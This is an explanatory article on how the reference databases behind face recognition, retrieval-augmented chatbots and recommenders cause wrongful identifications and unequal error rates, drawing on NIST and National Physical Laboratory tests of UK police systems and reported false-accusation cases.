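# Harms from the Reference Database Behind an Accurate Model

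## What is a reference database, and how can it do harm?

A reference database is the set of stored records that an AI system searches to answer a query. Police software compares a face from a security camera with photographs from earlier arrests. A customer-service chatbot searches a company's manuals before it writes a reply, and a shopping site chooses what to display from its list of products. All three use a trained model to search the database. Even when the model is very accurate, what the database contains or lacks can cause a wrongful arrest, a false answer or lopsided recommendations.

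The name varies by field. In face search, the database is called the gallery, or the watchlist if it consists of people someone is looking for. The set of documents a chatbot searches is called its knowledge base, and the set of items a recommender system can show is called its catalogue.

### How it differs from training data

Before release, developers use training data to set the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. The finished model runs without that data. The reference database is stored outside the weights, and the system reads it when it handles a query. Whoever runs the system can add or delete records without changing the model.

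Face recognition shows the separation clearly. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that developers train a neural network on whatever labelled photographs they have, and that the network is then used mostly on people who do not appear in those photographs. The network does not itself represent any particular person, so a search returns a name only because somebody put a photograph with that name into the gallery.

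A gallery can also be short-lived. Under the College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance, British forces that scan crowds with live cameras load the watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment, so that it is current. The Metropolitan Police, London's force, deletes each list within 24 hours after the deployment ends. When someone asked for the age, gender and ethnicity of the people on its ten most recent lists, the force replied that it no longer held the information.

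Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, tested how a model's answers change when its database is replaced but its weights stay the same. They asked the model who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, first using a copy of Wikipedia from 2016 and then one from 2018. The model answered about 70% of the questions correctly when the copy came from the right year. It correctly named only 12% of the 2016 office-holders with the 2018 copy, and only 4% of the 2018 office-holders with the 2016 copy.

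### One query in three systems

A face search starts with a probe, an image of the person someone wants to identify. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that relate to the person's identity. It then compares this template with those stored in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score.

The operator can set a threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. A 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 as the setting in some live police systems. Alternatively, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, and a person judges them. Investigators often use this method when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. British police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody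 images in the Police National Database, according to the government summary *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025). A trained operator and then an investigating officer must review the results.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a method in which a language model receives retrieved documents and writes its answer from them. The version that Lewis and colleagues built, which gave the method its name, works as follows:

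1. Before any question arrives, the builders cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turns each passage into a vector, again a list of numbers, and an index stores the vectors.
2. A second network turns the user's question into a vector of the same length.
3. The retriever, the component that selects documents, scores passages by the inner product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). It passes on a handful with the highest scores.
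4. The language model reads the question together with each passage and generates text. Passages with higher scores count for more in the final answer.

Many later systems paste the retrieved passages into the prompt of a general-purpose language model. The weights also contribute to the answer in both designs. On one standard set of questions, the 2020 model gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it.

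In a recommender system, opening an app usually serves as the query. The system has a profile of the user, built from past clicks, purchases or ratings. A fast first step picks perhaps a few hundred candidate items from the catalogue. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to click on, buy or watch each one, and ranks them. The app shows the top few. Only items in the catalogue can appear, and they compete for exposure, meaning a share of the recommendation slots or of users' attention.

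### Five properties that can cause harm

Several of the examples below involve Facewatch, a British company whose cameras alert shop staff when someone on its watchlist walks in.

- Composition, the shares of different groups, viewpoints or kinds of item: if a matcher confuses people only with others of their own demographic group, a special case in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, then someone whose group fills half the gallery has far more possible false matches in it than someone whose group fills a hundredth.
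- Size: when the software compares the probe with every stored face, each additional face is another chance of a false match, although some algorithms compensate for this.
- Wrong or outdated entries: staff escorted Danielle Horan out of two shops in Greater Manchester after a false accusation of stealing about £10 worth of goods had put her on the Facewatch watchlist, as Asian Trader reported.
- Missing entries: the Metropolitan Police launched its new system for searching stored images with only some of its custody photographs available, so a search could miss a suspect whom the force had already photographed.
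- Planted entries: a former security guard alleges that shops using Facewatch put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a Guardian report.

The guard's allegation is one person's word and doesn't show how common the practice is. But it is hard to dispute that it could happen, since shop staff supply the accusations. Similarly, anyone who can edit a page that a text knowledge base draws on can plant a passage there. A collection of documents can also lean heavily to one side of a disputed question without containing any false statements.

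### Three meanings of "accurate"

A claim that such a system is accurate can mean that the comparison is right, that the returned record is true, or that the decision based on the record is right. The comparison is right if, for example, the two photographs show the same person or the passage concerns the question. A right comparison does not guarantee a true record or a right decision.

Byron Long's case shows the difference between the first two. Staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff accused him of having stolen £75 worth of products on an earlier visit. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports that the shop's video showed he had paid for his purchase, £7 worth of cat treats. Facewatch and B&M both blamed human error and denied any technical failure. They were probably right about the matching, since the man in the shop was the man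 on the list. But the entry about him was false, and a better matcher would only have found him more reliably. The shop's staff said the video that cleared him was due to be deleted in three days.

In Warren Rajah's case the error came later still, when staff approached the wrong customer. Managers at a Sainsbury's in London surrounded him in an aisle and made him leave the shop. Paul reported in *Sainsbury's apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket* that the system had flagged another shopper and that Rajah was not in the Facewatch database. The Independent added that the other shopper was on file as an offender and was in the shop at the time. So the comparison was right, and nobody has suggested that the record was false.

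This matters for reading vendors' accuracy figures. Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). If the remaining 0.02% refers to alerts, about ten of the 49,372 alerts the company sent in October 2025 would be wrong. But an alert on Long or Horan would presumably count as correct. Over a year, Big Brother Watch has been in contact with 21 people whom shops had wrongly flagged, and that figure includes only people who reached a campaign group.

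Courts have also begun to treat the decision as a separate matter. In November 2026 a US federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit proceed against a detective who allegedly relied on a face match alone. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge reasoned that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. The match in that case was also wrong, but the principle would apply to a correct one.

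The three meanings carry over to RAG. When Lewis and colleagues used the 2016 Wikipedia to answer questions about 2018, the retriever could find the right article and the model would still give the previous president's name.

### Two error rates, and who bears the errors

Two easily confused rates describe how often a face search links the wrong people. The false match rate is the chance that one comparison between two different people produces a match. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. NIST measures the second rate in its fingerprint tests by searching for people who have no record in the database. One search may involve millions of comparisons, so even a tiny false match rate can result in a substantial false positive identification rate. A simple formula links the two rates to the size of the gallery.

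A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. Grother and colleagues point out that if the software has no threshold and always returns a fixed number of candidates, the false positive identification rate is 100%, because a search for someone who is not in the gallery still returns a full list of wrong faces. Only the people who review the list can then prevent a false match, and the evidence on their ability is mixed.

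A false alert rate also depends on what it is a percentage of. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police's live deployments in 2024–25 produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of the total. The force prefers a figure of 0.0003%, which the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* explains is a share of the more than three million faces that passed the cameras. Both figures are correct, but an officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the first, while the second measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged.

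The headline result for the Police National Database, a match in over 99% of searches, applies only when the right person is in the gallery. Someone the police have never detained may not be there, and then the top candidate must be someone else. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) tries to detect such searches. It uses a classifier to predict whether the person in the probe is in the gallery, based on where the top candidate's other stored photographs rank in the results. The method worked on mugshot-quality images and on blurred or low-resolution ones, but it needs several photographs of the same person on file.

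A false match involves two people and can harm either of them. With live cameras, it harms the person being filmed. South East Londoner reported that officers in London held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents to prove he was not the man on the watchlist.

When police search a database using a stored image of an unknown suspect, the person at risk is whoever's photograph comes back. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, describes a woman who spent six months in jail; her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated a face match as sufficient grounds. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. People who are wrongly matched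 did nothing to prompt the search. The British database is searched 25,000 times a month, and each search could wrongly return anyone whose custody image is in it, for as long as the image stays there.

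## How can an equally accurate matcher make unequal errors?

A police force can wrongly flag far more innocent men than innocent women even if its matcher tells women apart exactly as well as it tells men apart. The difference comes from how many people are in the gallery and which groups they belong to.

### Size

Consider a search for someone who is not in a gallery of N people. Call the false match rate P_1. Each comparison then has a chance P_1 of wrongly producing a match and a chance 1 − P_1 of correctly producing none. The search as a whole comes out right only if all N comparisons do. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the others, the chance of this is 1 − P_1 multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match, P_N, is whatever remains:

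P_N = 1 − (1 − P_1)^N

This is the false positive identification rate. As long as N × P_1 is well below 1, P_N roughly equals N × P_1, so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many false matches. NIST's slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) give the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 would set off an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce five false alerts. With 100,000 people on the list, the same matcher would wrongly flag 9.5% of visitors, and with a million it would flag 63%. Operators usually respond to a larger gallery by raising the threshold.

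Database size also matters when the software has no threshold and returns the most similar face. The more faces the database holds, the more closely the best wrong match is likely to resemble the person being searched for. This could mislead a witness who later sees that face in a photo lineup, but according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), there is little if any research on lineups whose suspect came from a face search.

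### Composition

The formula above uses one false match rate for every pair of people. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, split it by group. For a probe from group x and a gallery that contains groups x and y:

P_N(x) = 1 − (1 − P_1(x,x))^(N_x) × (1 − P_1(x,y))^(N_y)

N_x and N_y are the numbers of people from groups x and y in the gallery. P_1(x,x) is the false match rate for two different people who both belong to group x, and P_1(x,y) is the rate for one person from each group. As before, a search avoids a false match only if every comparison does, so the probabilities of avoiding one are multiplied together, and each further group in the gallery adds another factor.

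In a hypothetical gallery of 100,000 people from groups A and B, the false match rate is 1 in a million within either group and 1 in 10 million across groups.

| Share of the gallery from group A | Chance of a false match, probe from A | Chance of a false match, probe from B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 8.7% | 1.9% |

In the last row, a probe from A goes through 90,000 comparisons with a false match rate of 1 in a million and 10,000 with a rate of 1 in 10 million. The expected number of false matches per search is 0.091, which gives an 8.7% chance of at least one. For a probe from B, the expected number is only 0.019. Someone from A who is not on the list is therefore more than four times as likely to set off a false alert, even though the matcher is equally accurate for both groups. Drozdowski and his co-authors call this the watchlist imbalance effect.

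The number of people wrongly flagged also depends on how many from each group pass the camera. If 1,000 people from A and 10,000 from B walk past, and none of them is on the list, the system with the 90% gallery would flag about 87 from A and 188 from B. Group B would have more false alerts in total, even though each member of A would be more likely to be flagged.

A test of the matcher alone can miss these unequal errors entirely. *Fairness in Biometrics* (de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2020) proposes a fairness score that counts only false matches between people of the same group, on the grounds that false matches between people of different groups are much rarer. This is reasonable for the one-to-one checks the score was designed for, such as confirming that a traveller is the person in the passport. But the matcher in the example would get a perfect score on false matches.

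### Why false matches tend to stay within a group

The imbalance effect arises because false matches are rarer across groups than within them. If the two rates were equal, the two-group formula would reduce to the simple one, and everyone in the example would face a 9.5% risk whatever the mix of the gallery. If people were never falsely matched across groups, a gallery that is 90% A would make the risk almost nine times as high for A as for B.

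People of the same sex and ancestry tend to share facial features, such as the shape of the nose. A matcher that uses these features to tell people apart will tend to give two strangers a higher score if they are of the same sex and race. *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) reports that Howard, Sirotin and Vemury found this in one commercial algorithm in 2019.

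Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) then checked whether the effect was specific to that product. In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, they ran photographs of 333 volunteers through five more commercial face algorithms. For each volunteer, they looked at the highest scores against other people, since these produce false matches. With all five algorithms, these scores were higher when the other people shared the volunteer's sex and race. An algorithm that compares irises showed no such pattern. Researchers think iris texture forms largely by chance as the body develops, so even one person's two eyes differ.

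It may be possible to weaken the effect. Sex and race accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the face scores. When the researchers removed the patterns linked to sex and race, the difference between same-group and cross-group scores shrank. Accuracy fell somewhat, though the best algorithm still separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs better after the removal than its rivals did before it. However, the researchers were adjusting a table of average scores for 333 people whose sex and race they knew, and rebuilding an algorithm that has to handle strangers would be harder.

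The pattern persists in newer software. NIST's 2025 slides cover dozens of algorithms and report that two people from different groups were perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to produce a false match than two from the same group. NIST drew its groups from widely separated parts of the world, so the difference is presumably smaller where people's ancestry is more mixed. The algorithms also don't completely separate the sexes, as NIST reports significant false match rates between males and females aged 12 to 20.

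False matches within a group may also be harder for people to catch. In slides that NIST (2022) published, Howard and Sirotin argue that a reviewer has more trouble rejecting a wrong candidate of the same sex and race as the probe. They cite a study in which users of face recognition software made errors 50% to 60% of the time. Their argument fits the observation in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that false arrests mostly involve two people from the same demographic group.

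### Experiments with different galleries

Few real matchers have equal false match rates for all groups. Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. How often a group is falsely matched therefore depends on both the matcher's error rate for that group and the gallery's composition, and one can raise the number of false matches while the other lowers it.

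In a hypothetical example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the matcher never matches a woman with a man. Although women make up only a fifth of the gallery, about 18% of searches for women who are not in it produce a false match, compared with 0.8% for men.

Drozdowski and colleagues tested the opposite possibility, that a skewed gallery could make the group with the lower false match rate worse off. They selected about 13,000 people with passport-style photographs from MORPH, a public collection of mugshots, and removed twins, duplicates and mislabelled images. They used ArcFace, an open-source matcher from 2018. In one-to-one comparisons, two different women were almost four times as likely to match falsely as two different men. False matches between a man and a woman were about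 a tenth as common as those within a sex.

The researchers then searched galleries that were balanced by sex, 75% one sex or 90% one sex. With the balanced gallery, women had more false matches, as expected from the matcher. Mostly female galleries widened the gap. When the gallery was 75% male, the rates for the two sexes were nearly identical, and when it was 90% male, men had more false matches than women. The formula explains why the reversal happened between those two points. If cross-sex matches are ignored, a fourfold difference in the false match rate cancels out when the gallery has four men for every woman, making it 80% male.

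Today's leading algorithms are much more accurate than ArcFace. Other tests have found the same relation between gallery and error, though none of those described below exactly repeats the 2021 experiment.

Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, tested several networks on photographs of celebrities. They measured how often the most similar image in the gallery showed the right person, who was always in it. Raising the proportion of either sex in the gallery lowered accuracy for that sex. Adding more photographs of each person raised accuracy, because the software had more chances to find the right one. The composition of a gallery therefore has to be measured in people as well as in images.

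Cherepanova and her co-authors also describe how an audit can make a model look fairer than it is. Being rare in the training data tends to lower a group's accuracy, but being rare in the gallery raises it because the group has few lookalikes there. Developers commonly split one dataset at random into training and test parts, so the group is rare in both and the two effects partly cancel.

Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, tried to isolate the gallery's effect. They used MORPH again, with a newer version of ArcFace and two other matchers. In one-to-one comparisons with ArcFace, scores for the same person and for different people were slightly less well separated for white women than for Black women. In searches the order reversed, and separation was worst for Black women. But the collection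 had 5,928 Black women and 2,798 white women. When the researchers gave each group the same number of people and images, the difference between the two groups of women almost disappeared.

Group sizes in the gallery probably explain only part of the disparity, rather than nearly all of it as that result would suggest. On another measure, which used only the most extreme scores, Black women remained clearly worse off with ArcFace even when the gallery was balanced. This measure seems the better guide to false matches because the most extreme scores are the ones that produce errors.

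For a current example, NIST searched a gallery of about 350,000 people from eight groups, defined by sex and region of birth and unequal in size, as they usually are in practice. With one algorithm, 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery returned another East Asian woman. The equivalent rate for East European men was about 1 in 1,300, so the rate for East Asian women was roughly 80 times as high. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women and 17,188 East European men. If the formula holds for this algorithm, the difference in group size accounts for a factor of about 5.5, and the matcher itself for the remaining factor of about 15. NIST warns readers not to apply its false positive rates to other galleries. The British laboratory tests in the next section are closer to police practice.

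### When the formula goes wrong

The formula predicted the ratio of false matches between women and men very accurately, but it predicted somewhat more false matches than Drozdowski and colleagues observed. One likely reason is that it assumes comparisons are independent, when all the comparisons in a search use the same probe and some faces resemble many others. Suppose that 1,000 searches produce ten false matches. If the matches are spread over ten people, ten searches have gone wrong, but if they all come from one person's search, only one has, even though the false match rate is the same. On this evidence, the formula is a good way to compare groups but a poor way to forecast how many false alerts a system will produce.

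With some products, the false positive identification rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. Most search algorithms compare the probe with every record, according to NIST, but a significant minority do not. Some developers build an index so the software can skip most comparisons. Others rescale each score based on the rest of the gallery, so the score for the same two photographs can change when somebody adds or deletes other people's records. Grother and colleagues also found highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. A buyer has to run actual searches to find out whether a product behaves this way.

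Where the imbalance does exist, the obvious remedy is a higher threshold, which NIST recommends setting for the group with the highest false positive rate. This protects that group but causes more missed matches in every group. Drozdowski and his co-authors suggest future research on two alternatives, varying the threshold by demographic group and adding synthetic faces to balance the gallery. The synthetic faces would help little by their own formula, because extra faces from group B cannot reduce the number of people in group A whom a probe from A might resemble. They can only raise the risk for B.

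### The people whose photographs are on file

When police search stored mugshots, the person at risk is someone on file, not the person in the probe as in the cases so far. A group's overall risk therefore depends on how many of its members are in the gallery.

Suppose two groups have 100,000 members each, and the police hold photographs of 30% of group A and 10% of group B. If every photograph has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up as a false match each year, group A can expect three false matches a year and group B one. The risk per person is the share of the group on file multiplied by the risk per photograph, so it is three times as high in group A.

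This disparity would exist even if the matcher's false match rate did not depend on sex or race. NIST notes that false match rates for fingerprints and irises are widely thought not to depend on such groups, and that the number of false matches in each group is then proportional to its share of the database. Switching from faces to irises would remove the imbalance among the people being searched for but not among the people on file.

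DNA databases raise the same problem. In a familial search, police look in the database for possible relatives of whoever left a sample at a crime scene. *The influence of relatives on the efficiency and error rate* (2013) estimates how often such searches would wrongly link unrelated people. The estimated rate of false identification for African Americans was much higher when the database had the demographics of a prison system, where they are heavily over-represented, though the overall rate stayed low.

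Everyone whose photograph the police hold runs the same risk, whether they come from A or B. The threefold gap between the groups may still be unjust, depending largely on how people came to be in the database and whether the innocent ever leave it. The shares of 30% and 10% are invented; a later section gives real ones.

Equal risk per photograph is a generous assumption. NIST shows that if false matches happen only within groups, a group's expected number of false matches is the false match rate times the number of its members in the gallery times the number of searches for its members. Suppose that, among people not on file, the police also run three times as many searches for members of A as for members of B. Each photograph from A then goes through three times as many comparisons that could produce a false match, and the gap in risk per person grows from threefold to ninefold.

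## What changes when the same algorithm searches a different watchlist?

Since 2022, Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), has tested four face recognition products for the police. All four tests used the same volunteers and collection of custody images. NPL knew how many people of each sex and ethnicity the collection contained, so it could estimate how often a product would make false matches on the smaller, less balanced watchlists that police use. For one product, changing the watchlist reversed which group faced the higher risk of a false match.

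### How the tests worked

In July and August 2022, NPL staff joined the police at five live camera deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. They brought about 400 volunteers aged 12 to 76 (405 in the first report, 401 in later ones). Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and others were police cadets. Staff took custody-style portraits and more casual pictures of the volunteers indoors and outdoors, and the volunteers added selfies. Each volunteer also walked past the live cameras about ten times, mixed in with the crowd. NPL kept the video and can replay it through any product.

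The gallery held about 180,000 images of some 116,000 people from the Metropolitan Police's custody records. It had roughly 30,000 images for each of six groups: women and men who had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. No real watchlist has this mix, and the force had never used one with more than 10,000 images. But a large gallery produces enough false matches to study, and equal groups remove the effect of the gallery's demographic mix.

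NPL ran searches with each volunteer's portrait in the gallery to see how often the software found the right person. It then took the portrait out and searched again, so any match had to be false. The later tests of still photographs included 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. No officer reviewed the results, so the figures measure only the software's performance.

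### From the test gallery to a real watchlist

The first product was NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, estimated its false alert rates on operational watchlists as follows:

1. Take the searches for people from one group, say Black women, who are not in the gallery. Count the false candidates that score above the threshold, separately for each of the six groups in the gallery, and divide each count by the number of searches.
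2. Multiply each of the six averages by the number of images of that group on the operational watchlist, divided by the number in the test gallery.
3. Add up the six results.

In a hypothetical test, 1,000 searches for Black women return 60 false candidates who are Black women and 10 who are Black men. The test gallery has 30,000 images of each group, and the operational watchlist has 300 images of Black women and 3,000 of Black men. Scaling each false-candidate rate by the change in the number of images gives an estimated 0.06 × 300/30,000 + 0.01 × 3,000/30,000 = 0.0016 false candidates per search of the watchlist, or one in 625 searches. Most of them would be men, even though the software confuses Black women with one another six times as often as with Black men. This method is the composition formula from the previous section with measured counts in place of assumed match rates, and it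 works as long as false matches are rare.

Mansfield applied it to two hypothetical watchlists, one of 10,000 images for London and one of 1,000 for South Wales. He assumed each list had the same mix of people as the local force's arrests in 2020/21. The table gives the estimates at a threshold of 0.56, the most lenient he tested.

| Person passing the camera | False candidates per 100,000 people, London list | False candidates per 100,000 people, South Wales list | London rate divided by South Wales rate |
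|---|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | 8 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Asian man | 98 | 1.5 | 65 |
| Black woman | 109 | 0.8 | 136 |
| Black man | 93 | 1.2 | 78 |
| White woman | 4 | 0.7 | 6 |
| White man | 17 | 3.1 | 5 |

The London and South Wales calculations used the same algorithm, threshold and volunteers' photographs. If only watchlist size mattered, every false match rate would be ten times as high in London as in South Wales. For Black women it was about 136 times as high (0.00109 against 0.000008), so the watchlists' composition accounts for a further factor of about 14. For White men, composition had the opposite effect, and the London rate was only about five times the South Wales rate (0.00017 against 0.000031). As a result, Black women were more than six times as likely as White men to be falsely matched in London, but about a quarter as likely in South Wales.

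These estimates rest on very few people. Only 17 volunteers (11 Black, four Asian and two White) had any false candidate above 0.56. White women and White men both have a rate above zero, so the whole estimate for White men must come from one man. Another volunteer matched five different people in the gallery at scores above 0.6, and NPL could not find out why. For Black women in South Wales, Mansfield claims only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. So the factor of 136 is very rough, and a different set of volunteers might not have produced the reversal. The general effect of composition is better supported, because Drozdowski and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with about 13,000 people.

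Mansfield advised police to set the threshold at 0.6 or higher where they could. At 0.6, the estimated London rates were about 1 in 4,500 for Asian men, Black women and Black men, and below 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. When NPL replayed the live video at that setting, at most seven volunteers had a false alert, and none of them was White. NPL judged that the imbalance was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. This is weak reassurance, because seven people are too few to show that the groups face equal risk. White volunteers made 45% of the walks, so if ethnicity made no difference, the chance of seven people all being Asian or Black would be about 1.5%, although that figure overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results.

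The police summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, stated more confidently that the product had settings with no significant differences between groups, and that searches of stored images had no demographic variation. The claim about stored images holds only for people who are in the gallery, whom the software ranked first every time. When volunteers were missing from the gallery, most of those with high-scoring false candidates were Black.

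Mansfield also suggests that a force could run a particular watchlist through the same procedure before a deployment. This seems practical, since the photographs and software already exist. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, similarly calls on all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the composition of watchlists.

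### A fault in the algorithm itself

A balanced gallery also helps show what composition cannot explain. The National Physical Laboratory's (NPL) *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. The headline success rate of over 99% came from searches without a threshold, but NPL also applied several thresholds to measure false positives. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives, but the software found only 91.9% of the people in the gallery. At 0.8, it found 99.0%, and 2.7% of searches for people not in the gallery returned a false candidate.

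The rate averaged 2.7% but varied widely between groups. It was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

The gallery held the same number of images for each group, so the differences between the ethnic groups, and between Black women and Black men, point to a fault in the algorithm. NPL did not balance the number of people, so some groups may have included more individuals than others, but this could hardly produce a 25-fold gap between Black women and Black men. The exact ratios are less certain. The standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, so "about 140 times as high for Black people" would be too precise.

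NPL also estimated which groups the top-ranked false candidates would come from, since the people at risk here are those on file. The answer depends on whom the police search for, because a false match tends to be from the same group as the person in the probe. NPL recalculated its results as if the probes had the same mix of groups as the census of England and Wales, and then the same mix as police arrests. Each row shows how the top false candidates would divide between the groups.

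| Threshold | People searched for | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal numbers | 17% | 19% | 20% | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| None | As in the census | 11% | 12% | 5% | 5% | 36% | 30% |
| None | As in arrests | 4% | 19% | 4% | 10% | 16% | 47% |
| 0.7 | Equal numbers | 20% | 19% | 37% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.7 | As in the census | 17% | 15% | 15% | 5% | 33% | 16% |
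| 0.7 | As in arrests | 4% | 27% | 9% | 16% | 14% | 29% |

At a threshold of 0.7, Black women make up 37% of the top false candidates if police search for equal numbers of people from every group, but 9% if they search for each group in proportion to its arrests. The National Physical Laboratory concludes from such shifts that the mix of people searched for can matter more than algorithmic bias.

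This is right about how many people from each group are wrongly returned, but it could easily mislead. Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests that NPL used. If they are 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the false candidates, they are still heavily over-represented. White men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the false candidates. The algorithm is as biased as before, but fewer searches trigger that bias.

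NPL also changed only the mix of probes and left the gallery balanced. A fuller estimate would adjust both, as Mansfield's method allows. It would also have to account for the gallery's size, because the Police National Database holds about a hundred times as many images as the test gallery.

The people whose faces police search also don't necessarily match the demographics of the local population or of those arrested. In 2025, 24% of the people South Wales officers photographed on the spot to check their identity were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7% of the local population, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

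### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in the Cognitec software in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing investigative leads, and according to one document, "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the decision the following month.

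The police had a serious argument, because a missed match can leave a dangerous person free. The council's lead for the database told DESIblitz that the reversal was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. NPL's results partly support this argument. At the strictest threshold NPL tested, 0.9, the Cognitec software missed about 8% of the people who were in the gallery. The miss rate was about 13% for Black people, 9% for White people and 2% for Asian people. These searches used good photographs, and the software would probably miss more people in blurred security footage.

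But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many real leads the police lost. Some of the missing matches must have been false, since the threshold was raised to remove false matches. To judge the decision, somebody would have to follow up a sample of searches at both settings and count how many of the extra matches at the lower threshold were correct. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether the technology only becomes useful if its users accept racial and gender bias.

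The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, replied that people check every match. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister explains that police must treat any potential match as intelligence rather than evidence, and make further enquiries before acting (Jones, 2026). A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces. The Home Office and the chiefs' council would not tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which of NPL's error rates is closest to police practice.

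It is doubtful that human review can make up for the bias. NPL did not test human review, and false candidates of the same sex and race as the probe may be the hardest for a reviewer to reject. In the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But nobody knew how many people the police had questioned because of a false match, and the next section describes a wrongful arrest, the Choudhury case.

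Outside scrutiny came late. Ministers knew of the bias in October 2024, according to another written answer, Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the data protection regulator heard about it only in late November 2025. ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing. Two of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces said in a statement from their association, the APCC, that police seemed to have deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

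The government then asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine searches of stored images, and the inspectorate's report appeared in November 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, police made 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If the 74% and the earlier 56% measure the same thing, searches now produce possible matches more often than before the police first raised the threshold.

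The inspectors' findings weaken the Home Office's defence. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred probes and images with several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. So police do not apply the safeguard consistently, and the people the algorithm most often flags by mistake are most at risk when they don't. The chiefs' council welcomed the report for recognising the technology's "exciting possibilities".

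### Two newer algorithms

The government plans to replace the Cognitec software with an algorithm from Idemia, a French company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a false match was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave perfect results for every group.

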